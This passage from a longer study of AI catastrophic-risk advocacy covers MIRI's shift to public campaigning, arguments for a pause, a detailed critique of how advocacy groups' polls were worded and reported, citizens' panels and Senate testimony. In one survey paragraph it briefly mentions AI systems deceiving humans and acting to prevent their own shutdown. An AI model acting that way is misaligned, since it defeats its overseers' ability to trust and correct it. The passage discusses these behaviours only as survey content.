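MIRI had several reasons to think people were listening. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. At a Senate forum in December, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. These events show attention more clearly than agreement, since a shocking article also attracts readers who think it absurd. MIRI judged the public's responses "pretty reasonable", but based this on impressions.

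The update set out objectives for policy, communications and research. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it much better. If governments were not yet willing to stop, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI described its communications work, which would spread its view of the situation, as "instrumental support" for policy. Research would continue but would likely rank below the other two. When MIRI later revived its newsletter, Stewart, a new member of the communications team, wrote there without qualification that broad public communication and policy change were now the top priority.

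In a longer document on communications, also from 2024, MIRI ranked policymakers and their staff first among its audiences, followed by the people they consult, particularly advisers with experience in national security. MIRI did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It needed the general public's support because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. MIRI also thought that even unpopular measures were worth bringing into public debate.

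MIRI also wanted to keep speaking to highly technical people, partly because they made the best advocates and partly to put itself "on trial". It wanted somebody to hold it to a high standard and wrote that "only technical audiences can do that". Under this plan, the public would press politicians and specialists would judge whether MIRI was right. Some such division is sensible for questions about how neural networks behave. But whether the benefits of a halt would outweigh its harms is not a technical question, and MIRI gave the public no part in testing its answer.

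MIRI planned to be blunt in public. Advisers had told its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, to stay within the Overton window and save up credibility, but she declined, and MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window instead. She wrote that other groups were already making pragmatic bargains, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them. She also feared that legislators who had not grasped the danger would weaken any strong bill into a useless compromise.

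MIRI planned to produce a new website, a detailed online reference and a short book for general readers, and to support them with interviews and social media. It admitted that it could hardly measure which channels worked. It announced that it would not invest in grassroots advocacy or protests, because these did not suit its strengths and other people were making progress with them, though some of its staff joined protests as individuals. It was also not trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already scarce, and it hoped to find another spokesperson. Its charitable status limited its policy work, as Bourgon had noted, but left it largely free to explain the danger to the public.

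Readers of MIRI's communications plan disagreed about whether its basis was sound. One, who put the chance of extinction below 20 per cent, complained that MIRI based its demand to close an entire field on informal arguments and analogies, and offered no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another replied that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that a forecast for 2100 nearly always implies something about 2040 and 2070. The complaint matters more now that MIRI is addressing the public, because politicians and newspaper readers are less able than researchers to test the argument in other ways.

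MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the January update. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's greatest strength over a longer period was research. She argued that the debate needed stronger technical evidence for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, rather than philosophical arguments for the public. She expected more from influencing those laboratories and building an academic consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Regulators also needed to know what to measure, which nobody had yet worked out.

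MIRI partly accommodated her by setting up a technical governance team, which studies how regulators could check or enforce limits on AI. Thiergart was one of its first two members. The team planned to answer requests for comment from American, European and UN bodies and to examine AI companies' safety policies. This was still an attempt to influence policy from the inside, and MIRI expanded it at the same time as its public work.

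### A case for campaigning and a warning against haste

Holly Elmore, who had moved from animal advocacy to campaigning for a pause, wanted the field to go further than MIRI did. In September 2023 she argued that the field had used only half of the available methods. She argued first that advocacy can work, citing the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage in the United States, Prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving. These are all famous successes, so they don't show how often campaigns fail. Elmore admitted that it is hard to prove what caused these changes, but she thought even a small chance of success was worth taking when the danger was so great and so few people were campaigning.

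She also argued that the public had become reachable. ChatGPT had made the subject respectable, and polls after the pause letter found that between 51 and 61 per cent supported a pause, depending on the survey and the wording. She argued that legislators who knew that voters were behind them could resist the industry's lobbyists, and that companies with a bad reputation would have more reason to let outsiders inspect their models. She counted delay as a benefit too, because a few years might be decisive for AI, and even modest regulation can cause delay. American environmental law only requires federal agencies to assess the effects of certain projects, yet the average assessment takes 3.4 years.

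This is the weakest step in Elmore's argument, because a person can favour a pause in a survey and never mention it to a politician. She answered that campaigning would put pressure on politicians through letters, calls, protests and votes, but in 2023 hardly anyone had tried it.

Elmore also held that negotiating with companies (the inside game) and putting pressure on them (the outside game) help each other. In animal welfare, the Humane League campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute praises Tyson's investment in meat grown from cells. A company under attack from one group has more reason to deal with the other. In AI safety, almost nobody was applying pressure, though plenty of people were negotiating. Some insiders also depended on AI companies for their salaries, which could make them too ready to believe that only those companies could solve alignment.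 Ordinary people also found it odd that anyone would help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it.

She chose a global, indefinite pause on the most advanced models as her message. The message is short, and a pause would require companies to prove that their systems are safe instead of leaving everyone else to prove that they are dangerous. She thought "align AI" was too complicated for a slogan and "regulate AI" too vague. She also thought campaigners need not draft the law, since legislatures will debate and amend it. MIRI, by contrast, expected that process to ruin any law strong enough to matter.

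She took two objections seriously. The first was that if a pause limited computing power while researchers kept improving their algorithms, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. Raising the permitted computing power gradually, on a schedule, might reduce this risk, and she judged that the time gained for research outweighed the risk. The second was that the policy could become partisan. If Donald Trump adopted the words "Pause AI", his opponents might immediately reject it. She had no real defence against this except a broad coalition, but she thought AI would become a partisan issue whether or not the field campaigned.

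Others in the field worried that the appeals of 2023 had succeeded too well. One, who thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits, along with the bias, misinformation and other harms that ethics researchers had stressed, but nothing near extinction. The politicians and scientists who had warned of the danger would look foolish just as the most dangerous period began, and would be harder to persuade a second time. The writer therefore advised colleagues to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with the ethics researchers, who might well look right in five years, on outside evaluation, licensing and liability.

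In reply, others argued that even slow progress would make AI so impressive by 2033 that nobody would call the warnings silly. But if AI mostly helps people by then, the warnings might look even sillier. Either way, the advice to admit uncertainty about dates is sound. It makes a campaign's message somewhat less urgent, but protects the campaign if its forecast turns out to be too early.

An older concern was that even successful publicity could backfire, because people who hear that AI is powerful and dangerous may remember only that it is powerful. Critics of the rush for press coverage pointed to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had worried about AI's dangers and gone on to build the most advanced systems in the world. Supporters replied that the general public cannot start an AI laboratory and that governments could hardly restrain a technology they underestimated. This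 reply is more convincing about the public than about governments, which can fund their own AI projects.

### Why the turn came in 2023

Opportunity best explains the timing. MIRI had despaired of its own research by 2020 but did not begin its public campaign until 2023, so despair alone does not explain the move. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety went public that spring without announcing that alignment research had failed, and the Future of Life Institute even used its pause letter to ask for more funding for that research. All three organisations had an audience that had just discovered ChatGPT. They also helped create the opportunity they described, since each prominent warning made the next one easier to give, and MIRI named the success of its own communications as a reason to do more.

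MIRI went further than the others because it had lost faith in technical work. An organisation that expects research to succeed wants time and money for it, which is roughly what the pause letter requested. MIRI instead gave research a lower priority and asked for a halt with no fixed end. It does not seem to have changed course because it needed donors. It had held no fundraiser since 2019, and at the end of 2024 it still had reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024).

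Fear of industry lobbying appears later and in fewer sources. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that lobbyists were using the rivalry with China to derail regulation, and that politicians should listen to their voters instead. Elmore warned that if the field stayed quiet, the public would hear about AI from the companies. MIRI did not give lobbying as a reason in either of its two strategy documents. Lobbying was probably more of a reason to continue public work than to begin it, because in March 2023 there was little American legislation on advanced AI to lobby against.

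The explanation with the least evidence is that the organisations were responding to the elitism critique. Neither of MIRI's documents mentions it, although this omission proves little by itself, since organisations seldom credit their critics for a change of strategy. The Future of Life Institute did answer the complaint that it ignored present harms, and listed its earlier support for the EU's AI law and for American action on misleading claims about AI. But it was defending a letter it had already published, so those objections cannot have prompted the letter.

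MIRI's account of the good future stayed the same. In the January update, it wrote that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy". According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky wanted humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and then have the resulting smarter people work on alignment. Cremer and Kemp had objected to basing policy for everyone on such hopes, although MIRI's case for a halt does not depend on those hopes.

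## Commissioned polls and citizens' panels

Elmore's case for campaigning relied on surveys that showed support for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety quoted a survey in its press release. From the summer of 2023, catastrophic-risk organisations also commissioned their own opinion polls, paying for them and choosing the questions. A commissioned poll can show a hesitant politician that voters already hold a view. It also gives the organisation agenda control, because respondents can only pick from the answers it offers.

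### The AI Policy Institute's first poll

Daniel Colson, a former start-up founder, set up the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023 to run such surveys regularly. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* promised that the institute would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and press lawmakers to act. AIPI intended to concentrate on catastrophe and extinction, although much of the public discussion was about jobs.

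The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,001 American voters for AIPI between 18 and 21 July 2023. The wordings and results appear in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that Katja Grace's research group kept up to date until January 2024. Respondents had at least four chances to say that AI should slow down:

- After reading brief arguments, 82 per cent chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8 per cent chose speeding up.
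- Between slower and quicker "development and deployment", 72 per cent chose slower and 12 per cent quicker.
- 62 per cent agreed, and 26 per cent disagreed, that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed".
- 49 per cent supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, and 25 per cent opposed it.

The same people gave all these answers in the same few days, yet support fell by 33 points from the mildest wording to the strictest. Almost anybody can favour being deliberate, but a legal pause has to be enforced, and respondents may have thought about its drawbacks. An organisation that wants a high number can publish the result for the mildest wording, and an opponent can point out that support for a legal pause fell just short of a majority.

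YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, not at random from the electorate, and then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. For this poll it used Census Bureau data to weight by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023). If half of a sample are graduates but only 35 per cent of voters are, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else's as 1.3. This corrects the balance of education, but it can't correct for something nobody measured, such as a greater interest in technology among people who take surveys online.

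For a simple random sample of 1,001 people, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/1001), or about 3.1 points. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, for an evenly split question, where the uncertainty is greatest. AIPI announced a margin of 3.3 points. The difference probably allows for weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' and makes a sample less precise. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect, and the margin grows with its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), an academic institute that runs its own panel, reported a design effect of 1.67 for an AI survey of 1,320 adults, which raised its margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

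Weighting can affect a poll's margin of error more than sample size does. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 13 December 2023 had a larger sample than the July poll (1,222 voters) but also a wider margin of error (4.2 points). If AIPI used the standard formula, the design effect was about 2.2, and the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 540.

None of these margins of error accounts for the effect of question wording. The same people answered both questions, so sampling error cannot explain the drop from 82 to 49 per cent.

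### From the results to the press release

AIPI's launch release stated that 72 per cent of voters preferred slowing AI down, "compared to just 8%" who preferred speeding it up. In AI Impacts' record, the 72 per cent is paired with 12 per cent who wanted quicker development, and the 8 per cent comes from the question about going slowly and deliberately. AIPI seems to have combined results from the two questions. The error is minor, but other writers copied it.

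The release also gave two figures for the share of voters who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83 per cent in the opening lines and 86 per cent in the list of findings. The 86 per cent figure matches the recorded answers, in which 28 per cent thought it extremely likely, 25 per cent very likely and 33 per cent somewhat likely. AIPI's summary that 76 per cent believed AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race is less exact, because respondents had rated their concern about such a threat. The 76 per cent combines the 43 per cent who were very or extremely concerned with the 33 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned.

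The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated the 76 and 72 per cent figures. It also reported that 56 per cent were in favour of a federal agency regulating AI, 14 per cent were against and 30 per cent were unsure. AIPI had left the unsure share out of its list of findings, describing the result only as support "by a more than 3:1 margin".

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its weaker results too. It linked to the full figures, and a second release, *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, reported that "about half" of voters supported a legally mandated pause. However, AI Impacts warns that some organisations in its catalogue may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

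The final audience for the polls was Congress. In its launch release, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) named proposals by four legislators, including Schumer, and argued that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown because most voters wanted one. In January 2026 it surveyed voters in contested House districts and Senate races. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of voters in the Senate battlegrounds were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19 per cent were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, added that voters "want lawmakers to act".

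Examples of legislators quoting polls are easier to find than votes that a poll changed. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders cited surveys by Gallup and Semafor in which 97 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and 70 per cent thought AI was moving too fast. He told Congress it was time it "listened to the American people", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The surveys gave Sanders an argument for regulation he already wanted, as he had introduced a bill to halt the building of data centres. The 97 per cent figure also suggests a question so broad that both a supporter of a total ban and an AI executive who favours turning voluntary tests into law could say yes.

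### What happens when people can choose "the same pace"

Four months before AIPI's poll, Public First (2023), a British research company, asked 2,052 American adults about the speed of AI development. It found that 33 per cent wanted to slow it down, 39 per cent wanted to "continue to develop this technology around the same pace", 11 per cent wanted to accelerate it, and 16 per cent did not know. The 39-point gap between that 33 per cent and AIPI's 72 per cent is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on a difference between two samples of these sizes is about 4 points.

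Public First had let people choose the same pace, while AIPI offered only slower or quicker, so someone content with the present speed had to choose one of them or neither. If everyone in Public First's sample who chose the same pace had chosen slowing instead, the result would have been nearly identical to AIPI's, with 72 per cent for slowing, 11 per cent for accelerating and 16 per cent undecided. The match is partly coincidence, because the polls also differed in other ways. Public First surveyed adults and AIPI surveyed voters, and Public First finished its interviews on 19 March 2023, only days after the release of GPT-4 and before the pause letter.

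Two other surveys let people avoid taking a side. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 49 per cent thought AI development was too fast and 30 per cent thought its pace was fine, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. For *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), Verasight gave respondents an argument for each side and a seven-point scale between them. Forty-seven per cent leaned towards slowing development, 24 per cent leaned towards speeding it up, and 29 per cent chose the midpoint.

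| Survey | Choices | Slower | Middle | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | slow, same pace, accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIPI, July 2023, as AI Impacts records it | slower or quicker | 72% | not offered | 12% |
| AIMS, 2023 | too fast, fine, too slow | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | seven-point scale | 47% | 29% | 24% |

In all these surveys, more people wanted AI to go slower than faster, by at least 22 points. This is sound evidence about the direction of opinion, but it does not show that a majority wanted a change of course, because whether a survey found a majority depends on how many people with no strong view had to express one.

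Support for a pause varied in a similar way. In early April 2023 YouGov found 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but its respondents had just read a message supporting one. A week later, after YouGov changed some of the questions, support was 58 per cent. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, found 51 per cent support after showing people arguments for and against. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) includes a later YouGov survey that found 80 per cent support. Results differed even when polls used the same sentence. In a YouGov survey, 55 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 59 per cent in a Rethink Priorities survey and 70 per cent in AIPI's.

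People who favour faster AI development can also choose poll questions. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported another Public First survey, with a foreword by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes AI adoption. Respondents were asked whether the United States should prioritise the technological frontier or responsible development, even if responsible development let countries such as China take the lead. The frontier was chosen by 43 per cent and responsible development by 35 per cent. Yet only 23 per cent of people in the same research thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Both results are compatible with a public that dislikes the pursuit of superintelligence but would rather not lose a race to build it.

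Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, 62 per cent preferred regulating AI and 18 per cent preferred banning further research. When the alternative was unregulated development, support for a ban rose to 30 per cent, against 34 per cent for no regulation, as The Greek Courier (2026) reported.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2025

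The Future of Life Institute released a larger survey in October 2025 to accompany its Superintelligence Statement, a call to prohibit superintelligence. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online and by text message between 29 September and 5 October. The institute's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which matches the simple formula for 2,000 people with no allowance for weighting.

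Few people have a ready opinion about "superhuman AI", so Bryson Gillette described it to respondents as AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all mental tasks. The description was fairly balanced about what such AI might achieve, mentioning that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Bryson Gillette also told respondents that many AI researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks, but did not mention the researchers who doubt this. Respondents then rated lists of benefits and risks.

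When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 30 per cent of respondents said it never should be, and 34 per cent said developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed this 64 per cent as "not bought in", another 16 per cent as ambiguous and 16 per cent as "bought in". The two answers in the 64 per cent have quite different implications. Someone who wants proof of safety first may become a customer later, and many people who work at AI companies would also choose that answer.

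Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* distinguished respondents who never wanted superintelligence from those who wanted none until it was safe. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Fortune (2025) combined the two groups, reporting that 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until it was "provably safe and controllable", although nearly half of that 64 per cent had answered "never". The Future of Life Institute's own press release had described the figure in much the same way.

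The Future of Life Institute interpreted the smallest figure more loosely. Only 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes them as the only supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Tegmark then told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 per cent must include the undecided, the ambiguous, and people content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes, whom Bryson Gillette counted as bought in. The survey gives him good grounds for only 64 per cent.

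Respondents also rated several approaches to AI separately. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that AI was safe. These figures add up to 137 per cent, so at least 37 per cent of respondents supported both, although the two cannot happen at the same time. Those respondents were probably expressing a wish for caution rather than choosing a policy.

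The institute emphasised that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among the best-informed group, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the least informed. But Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do, and the answers it marked as correct included two of the safety field's main concerns, that AI can deceive humans and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who doubted these claims lost points and moved towards the less informed group, so some of the link between knowledge and worry was built into the score. Support for AI without restrictions was unusually high among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, at 46 per cent, and among those who worked in AI, at 52 per cent, though their jobs may explain that.

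Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after Bryson Gillette finished its poll. They found mixed opinions about AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in their 2022 survey. They asked about AI in general, so their results don't conflict with Bryson Gillette's, because many people can like the AI they use and still object to superhuman AI.

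### Two polls in September 2026

In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Support came from 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independents and 63 per cent of Republicans.

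The proposal combined a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause that would last until a new federal regulator had written rules. Voters who liked only one of these had to accept or reject both. Respondents also tend to agree with a proposal when they are shown no alternative.

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026), respondents chose between two opposing views: that AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of its benefits. Depending on the country, 45 to 51 per cent chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue.

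Support for a pause in the United States was therefore at least 17 points lower than Data for Progress had found that month for a pause combined with a ban. The difference was larger among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, of whom 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent wanted to carry on. Almost half of them also thought that America should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Elmore had feared that the issue would become partisan. It looks safely bipartisan in Data for Progress's figures, but voters may divide once an opponent brings up the rivalry with other countries.

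International cooperation on AI already divides American voters by party. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51 per cent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. MIRI's main demand is an international agreement, so this result is worse for MIRI than the answers to any of the questions about speed.

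European opinion is also less settled than the six-country survey might suggest. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a separate nine-country survey, concluded that Europeans use AI, see its benefits and want rules rather than bans. Most of the research covers rich Western countries, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* warns against assuming people elsewhere think the same.

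The polls put support for a pause at 49 per cent in 2023 and 68 per cent in 2026, but these figures do not establish a trend because the polls did not repeat the same question. Nobody has tracked support for a pause as carefully as unease about AI, which has grown. The Pew Research Center, which has no campaign to run, asked the same question in successive years and found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' catalogue. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that more Americans than before expected AI to do harm in their daily lives and in education.

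### How much people care, and about what

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. AIPI admitted in its launch release that AI was "less salient" than other topics, and AI Impacts put the share of Americans who considered AI the most important political issue in 2023 at under 1 per cent.

Rethink Priorities asked people in June 2023 how much they worried in daily life about the harm AI might do. Only 8 per cent worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time", and 68 per cent worried "only a little bit" or not at all. The answers had hardly changed since April, although in between the Center for AI Safety had published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the June survey, 59 per cent agreed with that statement, and many of them evidently worried little about AI in daily life.

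By the summer of 2026 far more people had used AI, but other issues still concerned voters more. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported that voters' top issues in July were threats to democracy (28 per cent), the economy (27), immigration (16) and health care (13), which leaves at most 16 per cent for everything else, including AI. The warnings from AI company staff that Common Dreams described in September came after the poll and may have raised that figure. Common Dreams also wrote that data centres had come to dominate the election season. People who object to a data centre near their homes may become allies of those who fear extinction, but the two groups may have different worries.

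When people rank AI's dangers, extinction seldom comes first. Public First let its respondents choose up to three important risks of advanced AI in March 2023:

| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increasing unemployment | 44% |
| More dangerous military robots | 34% |
| More misinformation and deception online | 31% |
| AI tries to take over or destroy civilisation | 30% |
| Biases built into AI | 24% |
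| Increasing economic inequality | 21% |
| Much higher electricity consumption | 15% |

Thirty per cent is high for an idea that many academics had considered fringe a few years earlier, and well above the figure for bias, one of the main concerns of the ethics researchers who had responded to the pause letter. The public does not clearly take either side of that dispute and worries most about work and deception.

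Other pollsters found a similar order. In AIPI's own survey, the most common of seven worries was that someone would use AI to hack personal data (81 per cent). Of five risks in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey of July 2023, voters were most likely to consider misinformation (79 per cent) and massive fraud (75 per cent) real. By 2024 misinformation had overtaken unemployment as the leading worry in Dupont and colleagues' research. In March 2026 seven in ten of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

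The Future of Life Institute wrote that the reasons against advanced AI with the most support concerned extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. Extinction scored 66 per cent as a reason not to build superhuman AI, but the lowest score on that list was 61 per cent, so the ranking rests on very small differences. The survey did not directly compare extinction with mass unemployment, which respondents rated in a separate set of questions about expert-level AI. In that set, 61 per cent considered mass unemployment a good reason not to develop the technology.

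Estimates of the probability of extinction are even less reliable. Public First offered six answers, from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 2, and the median answer for the next hundred years was 1 in 100. Over a quarter of respondents said they did not know. Rethink Priorities asked for the probability by 2100, a slightly shorter period, and got a median of 15 per cent. AI Impacts thinks that real attitudes "must be much lower" than this, because the same public rates nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as greater threats. People with no estimate in mind probably choose a point that seems reasonable on whatever scale the pollster provides.

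In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked people to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity in words instead of numbers. Between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country called it moderate, substantial or close to certain, and on average 12 per cent chose "close to certain". "Moderate" could mean 1 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another, so these answers are better evidence that people now take the idea seriously than of how likely they think it is.

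### From polls to deliberation

People usually answer polls in seconds and on their own. Fox News warns in its methodology notes that the wording and order of questions can influence results, and this is most likely when people have not yet made up their minds. One remedy is to give them time and information before asking. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research programme at the University of Maryland, included a briefing in its questionnaire on AI, with footnotes to sources such as the European Parliament. Respondents learn more than in an ordinary poll, but they still can't ask questions or hear what others think.

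The organisers of a deliberative forum choose a group of ordinary people, usually by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike a poll, which records current opinion, a forum shows what people might think if they had studied the subject. A poll is more useful to a politician who faces an election next month. A forum is better for deciding whether a halt to AI is wise, or what people would accept in exchange for one, provided that the organisers do not choose only speakers they agree with.

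During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI. Its eleven members were chosen by lot to reflect a range of backgrounds. They attended public events around the summit, questioned experts and discussed what they had heard. They asked for a global body to govern AI, a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions, and training for people whose work would change. Their recommendations combined the catastrophic-risk field's interest in international control with the everyday concern about jobs that shows up in polls.

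Eleven people are too few to represent a country, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The panel was useful for the reasons its members gave and for showing that people without technical training could follow the subject, which MIRI had doubted a decade earlier. Connected by Data chose the task, and nobody in government had promised to act on the recommendations.

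Anthropic organised a much larger exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public participation in technology. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, and further training rewards the answers that follow them better. Anthropic's staff had compiled the original list. The two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, to help write another.

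Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that win support across the groups. The organisers supplied some initial statements and removed contributions they judged hateful, duplicated or irrelevant. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Each person therefore judged only a few dozen statements. Nobody heard expert evidence or talked to another participant, so by the definition above the exercise was closer to a very open poll than to a deliberative forum.

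Anthropic reported in October 2023 that the public's constitution overlapped with its own by roughly half. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

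The exercise was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it did not bind Anthropic to anything. The company kept its own constitution for Claude, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise. This gave participants more influence than most poll respondents have. However, Anthropic had limited the question to how a chatbot should behave, so participants could not decide whether the company should build more powerful models, how fast it should go or what level of risk to the public was acceptable.

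A forum on the aims of catastrophic-risk organisations would have to put those larger questions to its members. The Superintelligence Statement provides an obvious occasion, because its signatories want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as a scientific consensus on safety. They did not specify how to measure buy-in. The polls of 2025 and 2026 show that a pollster could change whether a survey finds buy-in by changing the alternatives it offers. An assembly chosen by lot would be harder to steer, especially if supporters and opponents of the ban each chose half of the expert witnesses.

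## Testimony and direct work with legislators

Catastrophic-risk organisations have tried to explain to legislators how an AI system might escape its makers' control and what a law should do about it. They have done this at public hearings and, much more often, in private meetings. Legislators can't learn these things from polls, though polls can show them that voters would like AI to develop more slowly.

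### How testimony works

Witnesses can testify to a US Senate committee only if it invites them. Palmer (2007), in *Senate Committee Hearings*, noted that committees pay careful attention to which viewpoints they include. The chair issues the invitation, although in most committees the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Staff sometimes meet witnesses beforehand to answer questions and review procedure (Congressional Research Service, companion guide, 2026). An organisation that wants to testify therefore has to interest a senator or a committee's staff first, usually in private.

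Testimony puts an argument on the record under the witness's name, lets senators question it in front of reporters, and gives a committee material for a bill, though it binds nobody. The Congressional Research Service (2010) reported that the vast majority of Senate hearings are open to the public. Lobbying usually happens in private, and American law treats it differently from testimony. Federal disclosure law does not count testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, and a charity that gives technical advice at a committee's written request need not count the cost towards its lobbying limit. A private briefing needs no invitation from a committee, usually leaves no public record, and counts as lobbying for tax purposes only if the visitor takes a side on a bill.

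### The Senate in 2023

Executives and professors brought the argument to the Senate before the organisations did. On 16 May 2023 a judiciary subcommittee heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). On 25 July the same subcommittee, with Senator Richard Blumenthal presiding, heard Russell, Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). An observer who set out to copy down a handful of remarks about extinction found a surprising number (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*). The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, also raised present harms by submitting for the record a newspaper article about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023).

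Schumer, then majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were insufficient for the subject. That autumn he and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" for invited guests, which Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) described as closed-door sessions. The public could still read participants' written statements, such as those Schumer's office published in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In October, Tegmark spoke at the forum on innovation and offered five policy recommendations (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Bourgon of MIRI was one of seventeen participants in the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", on 6 December.

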